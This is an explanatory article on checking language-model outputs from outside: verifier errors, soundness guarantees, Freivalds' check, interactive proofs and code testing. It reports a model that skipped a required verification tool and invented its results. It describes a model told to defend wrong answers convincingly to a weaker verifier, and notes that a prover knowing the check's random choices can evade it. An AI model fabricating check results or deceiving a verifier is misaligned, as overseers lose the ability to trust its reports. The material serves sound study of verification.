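# Treating language models as black boxes: what checking with tools can and cannot guarantee about their outputs

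## What it means to check a model from the outside

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text, such as an answer to a question or a piece of code. Its answers read fluently whether or not they are right, so users need a way to check them. One approach looks for signs of error inside the model. Another tests the answer itself, by searching the web for a stated fact, running the code, or giving a proof to a program that checks proofs. This second approach treats the model as a black box, the engineer's term for a device that people study only through its inputs and outputs.

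### What the user can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as letting a person design inputs, send them to a system and analyse the outputs. White-box access also lets them examine the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the activations (the values the network computes as it works), and train the model further. Grey-box access lies between the two, and its most common form is access to output probabilities. A model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A provider that returns these probabilities, usually as "log-probabilities", gives the user a hint of how strongly the model favoured the words it wrote.

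Sources differ on whether black-box access includes the chain of thought, the intermediate steps that many models write out before they answer. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count a view of the raw chain of thought as black-box access. The glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses a stricter definition that excludes access to a model's intermediate computations. The stricter definition, which covers only inputs and outputs, is closer to what customers of the large providers get. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, no setting for its Claude models returns the raw chain of thought, and users see at most a summary written by a different model. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar policy of hidden reasoning and optional summaries. In 2025, Microsoft also listed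 log-probabilities as unsupported for OpenAI's reasoning models on its cloud service.

Even a model's full reasoning would not settle whether its answer is right. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out that an explanation does not necessarily describe how the model reached its answer. They propose "verifiability without transparency", in which the user ignores where the answer came from and checks its content, such as the steps of a derivation. This works equally well on a model whose weights anyone can download, so users can choose to treat a model as a black box even when they could inspect its weights.

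### One answer, or the model that gave it

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) describes a student, Bob, who asks a model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. Bob knows that the model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. That score is an average, so Bob can't tell from it whether this particular answer is right. If the question is an equation, he can substitute 42 and see whether the two sides are equal, which shows whether the answer is right without requiring him to trust the model.

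One correct output is little evidence that a model's next output will be correct. Suppose a model outputs "91 = 7 × 13". Multiplication confirms the answer, but a lucky guess would have passed the same test. Validating the model, as opposed to checking one answer, means estimating how often it will be right over some range of inputs. For that, someone has to draw a sample, find the correct answers and argue that later use will resemble the sample.

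Casper and colleagues note that a model has far too many possible inputs for evaluators to try from the outside, so they use rules of thumb to choose which to test, and the resulting tests have proved unreliable at finding failures such as backdoors, hidden behaviours that only a special trigger sets off. An outside tester also cannot separate the model from the filters a provider has placed around it, so the results describe the service as a whole.

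### The verifier and its two kinds of error

The verifier is the whole procedure that accepts or rejects an output. It includes any tools (external programs such as a search engine, a code interpreter or a proof checker) and any model that reads their results. The specification defines what counts as a correct output.

In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) warn that "a verifier is not an oracle". Their simplest example is a program that compares an answer with a key character by character, and so may reject "0.5" because the key reads "1/2". *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), an audit of such programs, separates defects in a checker's code from ambiguity in the specification. Rejecting "0.5" is a defect in the code if the task asks for a number, but correct if it asks for a fraction. If the task leaves the form open, the specification is ambiguous, and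 someone must decide what the task requires before the code can be fixed.

Rejecting a right output is a false rejection, and passing a wrong one is a false acceptance. Papers often call these a "false negative" and a "false positive", but the usage is not uniform. In *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of AI-assisted research in economic theory, a "false positive" is a mistaken objection to a claim, and the "false negative" is the flaw that the verifier misses. The plainer names avoid the confusion. With invented counts for 1,000 answers, the four possible outcomes look like this:

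| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 720 | 80 (false rejections) | 800 |
| Answer is wrong | 30 (false acceptances) | 170 | 200 |
| Total | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |

The false acceptance rate is 30 out of 200, or 15%, and the false rejection rate is 80 out of 800, or 10%. A user who has an accepted answer cares instead about the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which is 30 out of 750, or 4%. If the same verifier, with the same error rates, checks a weaker model that is right only 200 times in 1,000, it accepts 180 right answers and 120 wrong ones, so 40% of the accepted answers are wrong. Unless the false acceptance rate is close to zero, how far to trust an accepted answer depends partly on how good the model is.

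A faulty verifier also gives a false picture of the model. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study of coding agents that rebuild defunct software, reports 28 defects in its own verifiers. Of these, 24 caused false rejections and two caused false acceptances. The researchers had first blamed the model in all but one case.

### A verifier is a chain

Checking a model's output with tools takes at least four steps. Someone writes the specification, a model turns it into a search query or a test, a tool runs the query or test, and a model reads the result and gives the verdict. A fault at any step can reverse the verdict, even if the others work perfectly.

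Each cell below describes one fault that would lead the verifier to accept one of two wrong answers. The first is the claim that a certain historical archive holds 20 documents dated 1920, when it holds 4,772. The claim comes from *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026), an audit of a real research assistant. The second is a one-line program that reports a leap year whenever the year is divisible by 4. It is wrong for 1900, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400.

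| Link | The archive holds 20 documents dated 1920 | A year is a leap year if four divides it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The rule asks only whether the answer agrees with the search output | The rule itself reads "true for every year that four divides" |
| Query or test | The model searches one small collection that happens to hold 20 | The model tests 2023 and 2024 but no century year |
| Tool's result | The search stops at 20 documents and prints "Found 20 document(s)" | The test runner skips the test for 1900 and counts it as a pass |
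| Reading | The search prints the true total, but the model counts the 20 entries on the page | The runner reports a failure for 1900, but the model records a pass |

Both faults in the third row have happened. The archive's search tool correctly fetched the 20 documents that its limit allowed, but the text it printed didn't mention the limit. Jeffries showed three verifier models that text and the false answer that the archive held exactly 20 documents, and all three accepted the answer. All three rejected the same answer when the text read "Showing the first 20 of 4772 documents". The other fault involved the test runner. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had to drop 35 tasks taken from an existing benchmark because the program that read the test output counted skipped tests as passes.

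The final step of a check can fail even when the evidence is perfect. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave an automated fact-checker the claim that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions to the country. The search found the sentence that refutes it. The model correctly concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. Because no passage backed this verdict, a safety rule changed it to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

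Fixing only one part of a check may achieve little. Jeffries took 46 false answers that models had written from misleading tool output and tried two repairs. One changed the specification, so that verifiers judged whether an answer was correct instead of whether the tool output supported it. The other supplied the missing facts. With neither repair, verifiers accepted the false answers 96% of the time. They accepted 98% with only the changed specification, 61% with only the facts, and none with both. These were selected cases, so the rate may not be zero for others, but the pattern makes sense because a verifier needs both the right question and the means to answer it.

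Checks with tools commonly rely on a model to write the query and read the result, and this is often the same model whose answer is being checked. The check then depends on the black box it is meant to test, so one misunderstanding can produce both a wrong answer and a check that passes it. Yin and colleagues studied models that write verifiers as programs. In one banking task, OpenAI's GPT-6-astra wrote a verifier whose list of permitted operations omitted a harmless lookup that the task allowed. The verifier rejected all nine valid solutions. The trial solution the model wrote to test the verifier also left out the lookup, so it could not have exposed the omission.

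A long answer contains many claims, and a model usually has to split it up before any search begins. In *CAAFC* (2026), a fact-checking system that works this way, mistakes in the splitting step carry through to the final verdict, and the system cannot detect them automatically. A model can also skip the check. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether AI agents know when not to act, describes a case in which Gemini 3 Flash was instructed to call a verification tool before continuing, but made no tool call and invented the results. The record of tool calls is better evidence of a check than the model's statement that it made one, because that statement is also an output of the black box.

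Many systems also use the verdict to revise the answer in a loop. The model writes an answer, then a query or a test. The tool runs it, and the system adds the result to the model's input. The model critiques its answer in light of that result and rewrites the answer if it finds a fault. The cycle repeats until the model finds no fault or the system reaches a fixed number of rounds. Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) presented an early version in *CRITIC*, for models they called "black boxes". Comparing the final answer with the model's fallback answer, which is the one it would give with no evidence from a tool, shows whether the loop has helped or done harm.

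### Three meanings of "guarantee"

People use the word "guarantee" for three promises of very different strength. The strongest, which computer scientists call soundness, limits the chance of accepting any wrong answer, no matter how clever or dishonest its source. In the definition that Amit and colleagues use, a verifier has soundness error *s* if, for every question and every wrong answer, it accepts with probability at most *s*. The probability comes from random choices during the check and doesn't depend on which questions people tend to ask. Completeness is the matching promise for right answers, a proven lower limit on the chance that the verifier accepts them.

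A limit of this kind can apply to every output and still be weak. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an organiser who wants to know whether a conference schedule produced by a model contains a conflict. The organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet, draws one at random and checks it against the records. If the list has 50 requirements and the schedule breaks just one, a single draw misses the fault 98% of the time. That is the highest miss rate for any faulty schedule, including one designed to deceive.

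An average guarantee is weaker because it limits the error rate across many cases without making any single answer certain. Suppose experts have marked 500 earlier answers as right or wrong, and the user sets the verifier's threshold so that few of the answers it accepts are wrong. Statistical theory can then give an upper limit on the error rate for new cases, provided they come from the same source as the 500. The limit may no longer hold if users start to ask harder questions.

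A guarantee can be absolute in one respect and statistical in another. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) sets out conditions under which a verifier trained on examples rejects every faulty chain of reasoning for most problems from a given source. The paper also cautions that logicians use "soundness" differently, to mean that everything a formal system can prove is true.

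The third and loosest sense covers evidence that only raises confidence, such as a program passing the tests someone thought of or a search finding two pages that agree with a claim. *Theorist Toolbox* calls such checks "evidence, not proof", because a verifier that fails to break a claim has only failed on the attempts it made. If the model that proposes a result and the model that attacks it both rely on the same false lemma, the result survives. Which sense applies depends as much on what the check covers as on the tool. Running the leap-year program on 2023 and 2024 gives only this third kind of evidence. Running it on every year from 1600 to 3000 and comparing the output with a correct calendar shows whether the program is right for those years, whoever wrote it, as long as the calendar is right and the runner works.

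## Checks that hold no matter who produced the answer

Multiplying 7 by 13 confirms that "91 = 7 × 13" is right, whatever produced the equation. The general argument for this kind of checking has three premises. First, correctness depends only on the question and the answer, so the source doesn't matter. Second, for some questions, checking an answer takes much less work than finding one. Third, for some of these checks, there is a proven limit on the chance of accepting a wrong answer from any source, even one trying to deceive. Where these premises hold, a user can decide whether to accept an answer without looking inside the model. They hold for a narrower range of questions than people usually ask language models.

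### Soundness and completeness in full

Let *R* be the set of all correct pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* is a question and *y* an answer. If *x* asks for the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159, the only correct *y* is 53. If *x* asks for a factor of 91 between 2 and 90, 7 and 13 are both correct. Amit and colleagues define correctness this way, without referring to a model, and also allow for questions with no correct answer.

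Some questions, however, are about the source, such as whether a provider ran the model a customer paid for or a cheaper one. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) describes "proofs of inference", which certify that an output came from a given model but not that the output is right. Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues (2022), in *State of the Art Report*, make a similar distinction for rented computers. The provider returns the output of the customer's program with a proof that it ran the program faithfully, but the proof doesn't show that the program does what the customer wanted.

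Computer scientists call the source of an answer the prover. The verifier, *V*, is an efficient algorithm that may flip coins and put questions to the prover before it gives a verdict. Amit and colleagues state the two promises from the previous section, completeness and soundness, as conditions on *V*, with *s* as the soundness error:

- Completeness: there is an honest prover *P*\* such that, for every pair (*x*, *y*) in *R*, Pr[*V* accepts (*x*, *y*) after questioning *P*\*] = 1.
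- Soundness: for every prover *P* and every pair (*x*, *y*) outside *R*, Pr[*V* accepts (*x*, *y*) after questioning *P*] ≤ *s*.

Other definitions allow the probability in the completeness condition to be slightly below 1. Completeness means only that some prover can succeed, so a weaker prover may give a correct answer and still fail to convince the verifier. Amit and colleagues add that the verifier must do less work than the honest prover, since otherwise it could compute the answer itself.

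### Freivalds' check of a matrix product

In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds described a check that meets both conditions without asking the prover any questions. Suppose a user asks a model to multiply the matrices *A* = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and *B* = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]. The true product is [[19, 22], [43, 50]], but the model's answer, *C*, has 51 instead of 50.

To check *C* without multiplying *A* by *B*, the user picks a random vector *r* whose entries are all 0 or 1. The user multiplies *B* by *r*, multiplies *A* by the result, and compares this with *C* times *r*. If *C* is the true product, the two sides agree for every *r*. With the wrong *C*, the four possible vectors give these results:

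| *r* | *Br* | *A*(*Br*) | *Cr* | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | accept |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | accept |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | reject |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | reject |

Two of the four vectors expose the error, so one random draw catches it half the time. For matrices of any size, one draw catches any error at least half the time. If *C* is wrong, then *D* = *AB* − *C* has a nonzero entry, say in row *j* and column *k*. With the other entries of *r* fixed, changing the *k*-th entry from 0 to 1 changes the *j*-th entry of *Dr* by a nonzero amount, so at most one of the two choices can make it zero. A wrong product therefore passes one round with probability at most 1/2, and *t* independent rounds with probability at most 2<sup>−*t*</sup>. After 20 rounds that is less than one in a million.

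For two-by-two matrices, one round of the check takes 12 multiplications, more than the 8 that the schoolbook method takes to compute the product. For 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications, while one round of the check takes three million and 20 rounds take 60 million.

The probability comes entirely from the user's coin flips, so it doesn't depend on how often models make mistakes or which mistakes they make. But the model must give its answer before the user draws *r*. A deceptive model that had *r* = (1, 0) in advance could put any error in the second column without being caught. Amit and colleagues note that the same condition applies to checks that involve questioning, where soundness fails if the prover has the questions in advance. A user who lets the model choose the "random" vector therefore loses the guarantee, even if every multiplication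 is right.

### Claims that are easy to check in only one direction

Checking can take little work for one answer to a question and a lot for the opposite answer. A standard example is the question of whether a logical formula is satisfiable, meaning that some choice of true or false for its variables makes it true. For "(p or q) and (not p or q)", setting q to true works, and anyone can confirm this by substitution. Substitution is still quick with 100 variables. The assignment of values is a certificate, which is extra material that makes an answer easy to check.

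If a model answers that a formula is unsatisfiable, it gives no assignment to check. A failed search for one is weak evidence, because a formula with 100 variables has about 10<sup>30</sup> possible assignments and the search may have missed one that works. Most complexity theorists expect that some unsatisfiable formulas have no short certificate of unsatisfiability. Similarly, a user can check a timetable against its constraints, but a model that reports that no timetable can meet them has given the user nothing to check. A verifier that checks examples can confirm that a solution exists, but a rejection means only that nobody has supplied a valid one.

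### Putting further questions to the program

A checker can verify some negative answers if it can query the program again. *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1989) introduced program checking, in which a checker tests a program's answer to one input partly by running the same program on other inputs. The checker must almost always accept if the program is right on every input, and almost always reject if the program is wrong on the input being checked. It may do either if the program is right on that input but wrong on others.

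One of their examples concerns graph isomorphism. A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them, and two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. Suppose a program reports that graphs *G* and *H* are not isomorphic. The checker can test this report without a certificate that the graphs differ. It secretly picks one of the two graphs by coin flip, shuffles its labels at random, and asks the program whether the shuffled graph is isomorphic to *G*. If the report was true, a correct program answers yes exactly when the checker picked *G*. If the report was false, the shuffled graph gives no clue to which one was picked, so the program's answer matches the coin flip only half the time. A false report therefore passes *k* rounds with probability 2<sup>−*k*</sup>, the same rate as in Freivalds' check.

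The coin argument also works against an opponent who changes tactics between questions. Interactive proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985, cover this general case. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) describes them as an exchange of messages between a prover with unlimited computing power and a verifier with limited time and a source of random bits. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that they exist for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows as a polynomial in the length of the question, however long it takes. This includes showing that a formula is unsatisfiable.

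However, the honest prover may need an impractical amount of time. In *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), Chen, Kalai and Xi work with "doubly-efficient" interactive proofs, in which the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier in close to the time it takes to read the question. These proofs remain sound against dishonest provers with unlimited computing power. They exist for many, but not all, of the problems that Shamir's theorem covers. *iSMC* (2026) is a program that tests whether a hardware or software design meets a stated property, and a separate verifier can check its result through an interactive proof.

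Many practical systems offer a guarantee that doesn't cover every prover. *VRMaaS* (2026), a design for certifying the outputs of reward models (models that score other models' answers), distinguishes proofs, which are sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power, from arguments, which are sound only against provers that run in polynomial time. An argument typically assumes that some computation, such as breaking a cryptographic code, is infeasible. A prover that could do that computation could also get wrong answers accepted. Freivalds' check doesn't rely on any such assumption.

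Even a check that has been proved correct on paper runs as code, which can contain mistakes. *Does Your Result Checker Really Check?* (2004) used formal methods to examine checkers from LEDA, a commercial library for combinatorial and geometric computing, and found an error in one of them. Relying on a check that holds no matter who produced the answer therefore means trusting the verifier instead of the model. This is usually an improvement, because a verifier can be a few lines long, and people can study it once and use it many times.

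### Models trained to prove their answers

A sound verifier is of little use if the model can't prove its answers to it. Amit and colleagues tested whether models could be trained to do this. They define a model's verifiability as the probability that it answers a question drawn at random from a given source and the verifier then accepts its proof of that answer. A model is *β*-Self-Proving if this probability is at least *β*. It must then be right on at least a fraction *β* − *s* of such questions, since the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most *s*. That limit of *s* holds for each question separately, even though verifiability is an average over questions.

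Their experiment used greatest common divisors. To claim that the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53, the prover also sends two whole numbers, here 1 and −1. The verifier confirms that 53 divides both 212 and 159, and that 1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53. The divisions show that 53 is a common divisor. The sum shows that no common divisor is larger, because any number that divides both 212 and 159 must also divide 53. A false claim of 51 fails whatever numbers the prover sends with it. The check takes two multiplications, an addition and two divisions. It uses no randomness and has a soundness error of zero.

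The researchers trained small models, with 6.3 million parameters, on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested them on 1,000 new pairs:

| Training | Right answer | Right answer with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | not applicable |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for convincing the verifier | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers, proofs and intermediate steps of the calculation | 98.6% | 96.0% |

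The model trained on answers and proofs gave the right answer without a valid proof for nearly 39% of the pairs of numbers. The verifier would reject all of these answers, but it would never accept a wrong one. Training with rewards slowly narrowed the gap between correct and proven answers, over four million iterations and more than a month on one graphics processor. Showing the model intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, a method for finding common divisors, worked better and took only 100,000 iterations. The guarantee against wrong answers was complete from the start, and training changed only how often the verifier could accept the model's answer.

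The main limit is generality, because each skill needed its own trained model, and a person had to design the verifier and prove it sound. Most questions that people ask language models have no convenient certificate like the one known for centuries for greatest common divisors.

### When a person does the checking

Classical theory assumes that the verifier carries out every step correctly, which is unrealistic if the verifier is a person. The protocol that Zhang and colleagues published in September 2026 allows for human mistakes. The model states a claim, which stays fixed. In each round, the person asks for a detail and checks it. The person rejects the claim as soon as a check fails, accepts it once enough checks have passed, and rejects it if the rounds run out first.

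To decide how many are enough, the protocol keeps a running score that starts at 1. Let *q* be the highest chance that a correctly performed check passes a false claim, and let *c* be the lowest chance that the person performs it correctly. In the worst case, a botched check always passes. A false claim then passes a round with probability at most

*q̄* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

Each pass multiplies the score by 1/*q̄*, and the person accepts when the score reaches 1/*δ*, where *δ* is the chosen limit on false acceptance. For *δ* = 5%, the target score is 20. With Freivalds' check and a person who never errs, each pass doubles the score, so five passes are enough. If the person performs only 90% of checks correctly, *q̄* rises from 0.5 to 0.55 and six passes are needed.

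The paper's first theorem limits the chance of ever accepting a false claim to at most *δ*, whatever strategy the model uses. When the claim is false, the score either grows by a factor of 1/*q̄*, with probability at most *q̄*, or drops to zero, so its average never rises above 1. Such a score can reach 20 at most one time in 20, and a standard result in probability extends this limit to the whole review. The person can therefore base each question on earlier replies, as long as the bound *q* holds for the way they choose questions.

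The other theorem gives a lower bound on the chance of accepting a true claim. If an honest model gives a usable reply in round *m* with probability at least *a<sub>m</sub>*, and the person checks it correctly with probability at least *c<sub>m</sub>*, then this chance is at least the product of *a<sub>m</sub>* × *c<sub>m</sub>* over the rounds needed. The product shrinks with every round. In the example with six rounds and 90% reliability, the guaranteed acceptance rate is only 0.9<sup>6</sup>, or about 53%, even if the model always gives a usable reply.

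The conference schedule from the previous section shows how demanding this can be. With *J* requirements, one random draw exposes a faulty schedule with probability at least 1/*J*. For 100 requirements, a 5% limit on false acceptance and a person who checks correctly 90% of the time, the protocol needs 332 passed checks. The guaranteed chance that a faultless schedule passes all of them is practically zero. Checking all 100 requirements once would be less work and, for a careful reader, would settle whether the schedule is correct. Random checks are useful when each one has a good chance of exposing any error, as in Freivalds' check, but not when the only fault may be in any one of many separate items.

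The theorems also take *q*, *a* and *c* as given. *q* can be calculated for a matrix product or a complete list of requirements, but nobody has measured *c* for people doing these reviews. The value of *c* must also hold when a hostile model words its replies to make the check confusing. In one worked comparison for 20-by-20 matrices, five rounds of Freivalds' check met targets of 5% for false acceptance and 10% for false rejection, while multiplying the matrices directly missed the 5% target. That result depended on an assumed figure for how taxing direct multiplication is. With half that figure, both methods met the targets.

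Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which a second language model replaced the person. It could accept, reject or challenge the first model's answer, but it followed no prescribed checks and kept no score, so the theorems don't apply to it. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set across many subjects. The table shows how often the second model accepted the first model's initial answer unchanged.

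| Questions | Answering model and verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 | 109 of 190 (57%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
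| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

On the harder questions, Haiku accepted wrong answers at least as readily as right ones, so its approval was no evidence that an answer was right. When the researchers told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer on GPQA Diamond, Haiku accepted 12 of 198 such answers. It accepted 18 when they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed Sonnet to keep up a convincing defence. These rates are low, but they cover only two ways of deceiving one verifier, and a soundness error would have to cover every way.

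### A model's own critique against an exact checker

In an earlier experiment, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) compared a model and an exact program as verifiers. Their paper, *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, was presented at the ICLR conference in 2025. They gave GPT-4 tasks whose answers a short program can check. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, the player colours the points of a graph so that no line joins two points of the same colour. In Blocksworld, the player finds a sequence of moves that rearranges a stack of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with its words disguised.

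GPT-4 first answered each of 100 problems per task. In the self-critique condition, it then judged its own answer and tried again if it found a fault, for up to 15 rounds. In another condition, an exact checker replaced GPT-4 as judge and reported only whether the answer was right. In a third, the checker gave no feedback, and GPT-4 received the original question until the checker accepted an answer, up to 15 times.

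| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 judges itself | Exact checker, right or wrong only | Exact checker, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 9% |

Self-critique made results worse in every task except Blocksworld, mainly because GPT-4 rejected correct answers and then ran out of rounds on worse ones. When tested separately as a judge, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and 100 of 103 valid plans in Mystery Blocksworld. It also accepted wrong answers, including 320 of 3,071 wrong expressions in the Game of 24.

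Most of the gain from the exact checker came from letting GPT-4 guess repeatedly and keeping only a correct answer (last column). Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback mattered little. Blocksworld is again an exception, since success there rose from 60% to 87% when the checker also named the first mistake in the plan.

GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its error rates are a poor guide to how well current models judge their own work. A program that compares the colours at the two ends of every line, however, rejects every bad colouring, whether it comes from GPT-4 or any later system. But the program can't produce a good colouring, and GPT-4 still failed on 56 of the 100 graphs with 25 attempts at each.

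### Rice's theorem and claims about every input

A common objection is that correctness is undecidable, at least for programs. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns properties of what a program computes, not of its text. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

The leap-year program from the previous section shows why. If an algorithm could decide, for any program, whether it identifies leap years correctly for every year, it could also be used to decide whether any given program *Q* finishes. We could write a new program that runs *Q* and then, if *Q* finishes, works out leap years correctly. The new program is correct exactly when *Q* finishes, so checking it would tell us whether *Q* finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every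 program.

The theorem rules out a verifier that gives the right verdict on every program, but it allows one that never accepts a wrong program and sometimes rejects a correct one. For example, a verifier that accepts only a single leap-year program, which its author has proved correct, has a soundness error of zero. A more useful verifier requires a certificate, such as a proof that the program meets its specification, and checks the proof line by line, as proof assistants do. It will reject some correct programs because they have no proof in its formal system, but it need not accept any wrong one.

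Zhang and colleagues exclude claims about how a program behaves on every input from their guarantees. A certificate avoids this limit by giving the computer a proof of the claim to check instead. A computer may be unable to determine whether a program is right for every year, but it can always determine whether a given text is a valid proof of that. Many users also need only a limited range of inputs, such as the years from 1600 to 3000, and a computer can run the program on each of them with a time limit.

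### Claims without a specification, and claims about the world

A more serious problem for the argument is that many requests define no set *R* of correct answers. Two careful readers may disagree about whether a summary is fair or a poem is good, even when they agree on the facts. Zhang and colleagues exclude creative work, contested judgments and questions about people's preferences for this reason. A user can substitute a relation that a program can check, such as requiring a summary to be under 200 words and to mention each of a paper's four experiments. Any guarantee then covers only the substitute, which a misleading summary can satisfy.

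Chen, Kalai and Xi, as Zhang and colleagues describe their work, treat a task as a computation that occasionally requires a person's judgment, and they count those judgments as correct by definition. Their protocols let the verifier catch a wrong claim with only a few such judgments. This reduces the labour of supervising a long task, but it can't correct a mistaken judgment.

A claim about the world is either true or false, but the question and answer alone don't determine which. Whether an archive holds 4,772 documents from 1920 depends on the archive. A verifier can compare the claim with a catalogue and correctly establish whether they agree, but as Zhang and colleagues point out, this doesn't show that the catalogue is correct. In their schedule example, an organiser could check every session against its speakers' recorded availability and still have an empty stage because a speaker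 cancelled by telephone.

Better questions can't remove this limit. Suppose the archive lost 100 documents in a flood and nobody updated the catalogue. Everything the verifier can read is the same as if the flood had never happened, and a dishonest prover can answer every question just as an honest one would have answered before the flood. The verifier must then accept the old total equally often in both cases, although the total is correct in only one. To tell the cases apart, the verifier needs new evidence from the archive, such as a count of the documents on the shelves.

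## Running programs and tests

Running a program shows only that it gave a particular result on a particular input in a particular environment. The environment is everything else that can affect the run, such as the operating system, the library versions and the date. For example, the faulty leap-year program, which calls every year divisible by 4 a leap year, prints "true" when run on 2024. We can accept that it printed "true" without trusting the program's author. Any further conclusion needs another premise, such as that 2024 is a leap year or that the program will do as well on 1900.

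Even this fact depends on an accurate record of the run. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes early experiments on repairing the PHP interpreter, in which the altered interpreter was used in judging its own tests. It also describes a correction to the software that reads test logs for SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 coding tasks. The correction changed 79 verdicts, although the code and the tests stayed the same. Results also depend on the environment in which the tests run. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the research group evaluates models on only the 484 of the 500 tasks that it has validated on its own machines.

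Users can check a language model's answer by running code in three ways. They can test the answer itself if it is a program, run a separate program that checks the answer, or use a program to compare the answer with one they already have.

### Testing a program on chosen inputs

The usual way to check a program is to run it on some inputs and compare each output with the expected one. Passing any finite set of tests does not guarantee correct outputs for untested inputs, because a program could store the expected output for every tested input and return nonsense for all the others. To conclude more from a pass, the tester has to argue that a faulty program would probably have failed, which depends on which faults are likely and how the tester chose the inputs.

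The leap-year program is wrong for three years in every 400, such as 1700, 1800 and 1900, so a year drawn at random exposes the fault 0.75% of the time. A hundred random years have a 47% chance of missing it, and the tester needs about 400 draws for a 95% chance of catching it. A tester who remembers the rule about century years needs only one test. Random choices are enough for Freivalds' check because one draw catches any error at least half the time, but a fault in a program may affect only one input in a billion.

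Programmers often measure coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. Coverage can show that the tests never ran some part of the code, but full coverage is weak evidence that the code is right. The leap-year program has a single line, so a test on 2024 covers all of it but still misses the fault.

### Where the expected outputs come from

A test also needs an expected output, which someone or something has to supply. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define the test oracle problem as the challenge of telling correct from potentially incorrect behaviour for a given input. A tester can check a program that identifies leap years against a calendar, but no one has the correct output for a simulation of next century's climate.

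Testers who don't know the correct output can still check a property that any correct program must have. A program that computes sines should give the same result for *x* and for π − *x*, and a tester can confirm this without knowing the sine of either. Computer scientists call such a property a metamorphic relation. Checking such relations catches many faults, but a program that returns 0 for every input would also pass the sine check.

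More commonly, testers take the expected output from a trusted version of the program, but a trusted version also does things that nobody required. In PatchDiff, an audit that Wu and colleagues describe, researchers examined 877 patches (changes to a program's code) that three AI systems had written and that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. When run on newly generated inputs, 260 of the patches differed suspiciously in behavior from the fixes that the projects' own developers had written. The researchers inspected 77 of the 260 by hand, judged 22 wrong and four right, and could not decide about the other 51.

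Human judgement is an oracle too, but reviewers disagree. In another study that Wu and colleagues recount, 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches. Five developers judged each patch, and all five agreed on 118. More tests would not settle the other 71, because the reviewers differed about what a correct program should do.

### Wrong programs that pass

The first large measurement of false acceptances used HumanEval, a 2021 benchmark of short Python functions. In 2023, Liu, Xia, Wang and Zhang built HumanEval+, which has about 80 times as many tests. They generated new inputs with a model and by altering existing ones, and took the expected outputs from reference solutions. According to Gupta and Joshi, the extra tests lowered models' success rates by as much as 28.9%, and 11% of HumanEval's original reference solutions proved faulty. Added tests can also reject correct programs. Gupta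 and Joshi cite a 2026 study of MBPP, a similar benchmark, in which only about half of the programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones were found to be wrong on inspection.

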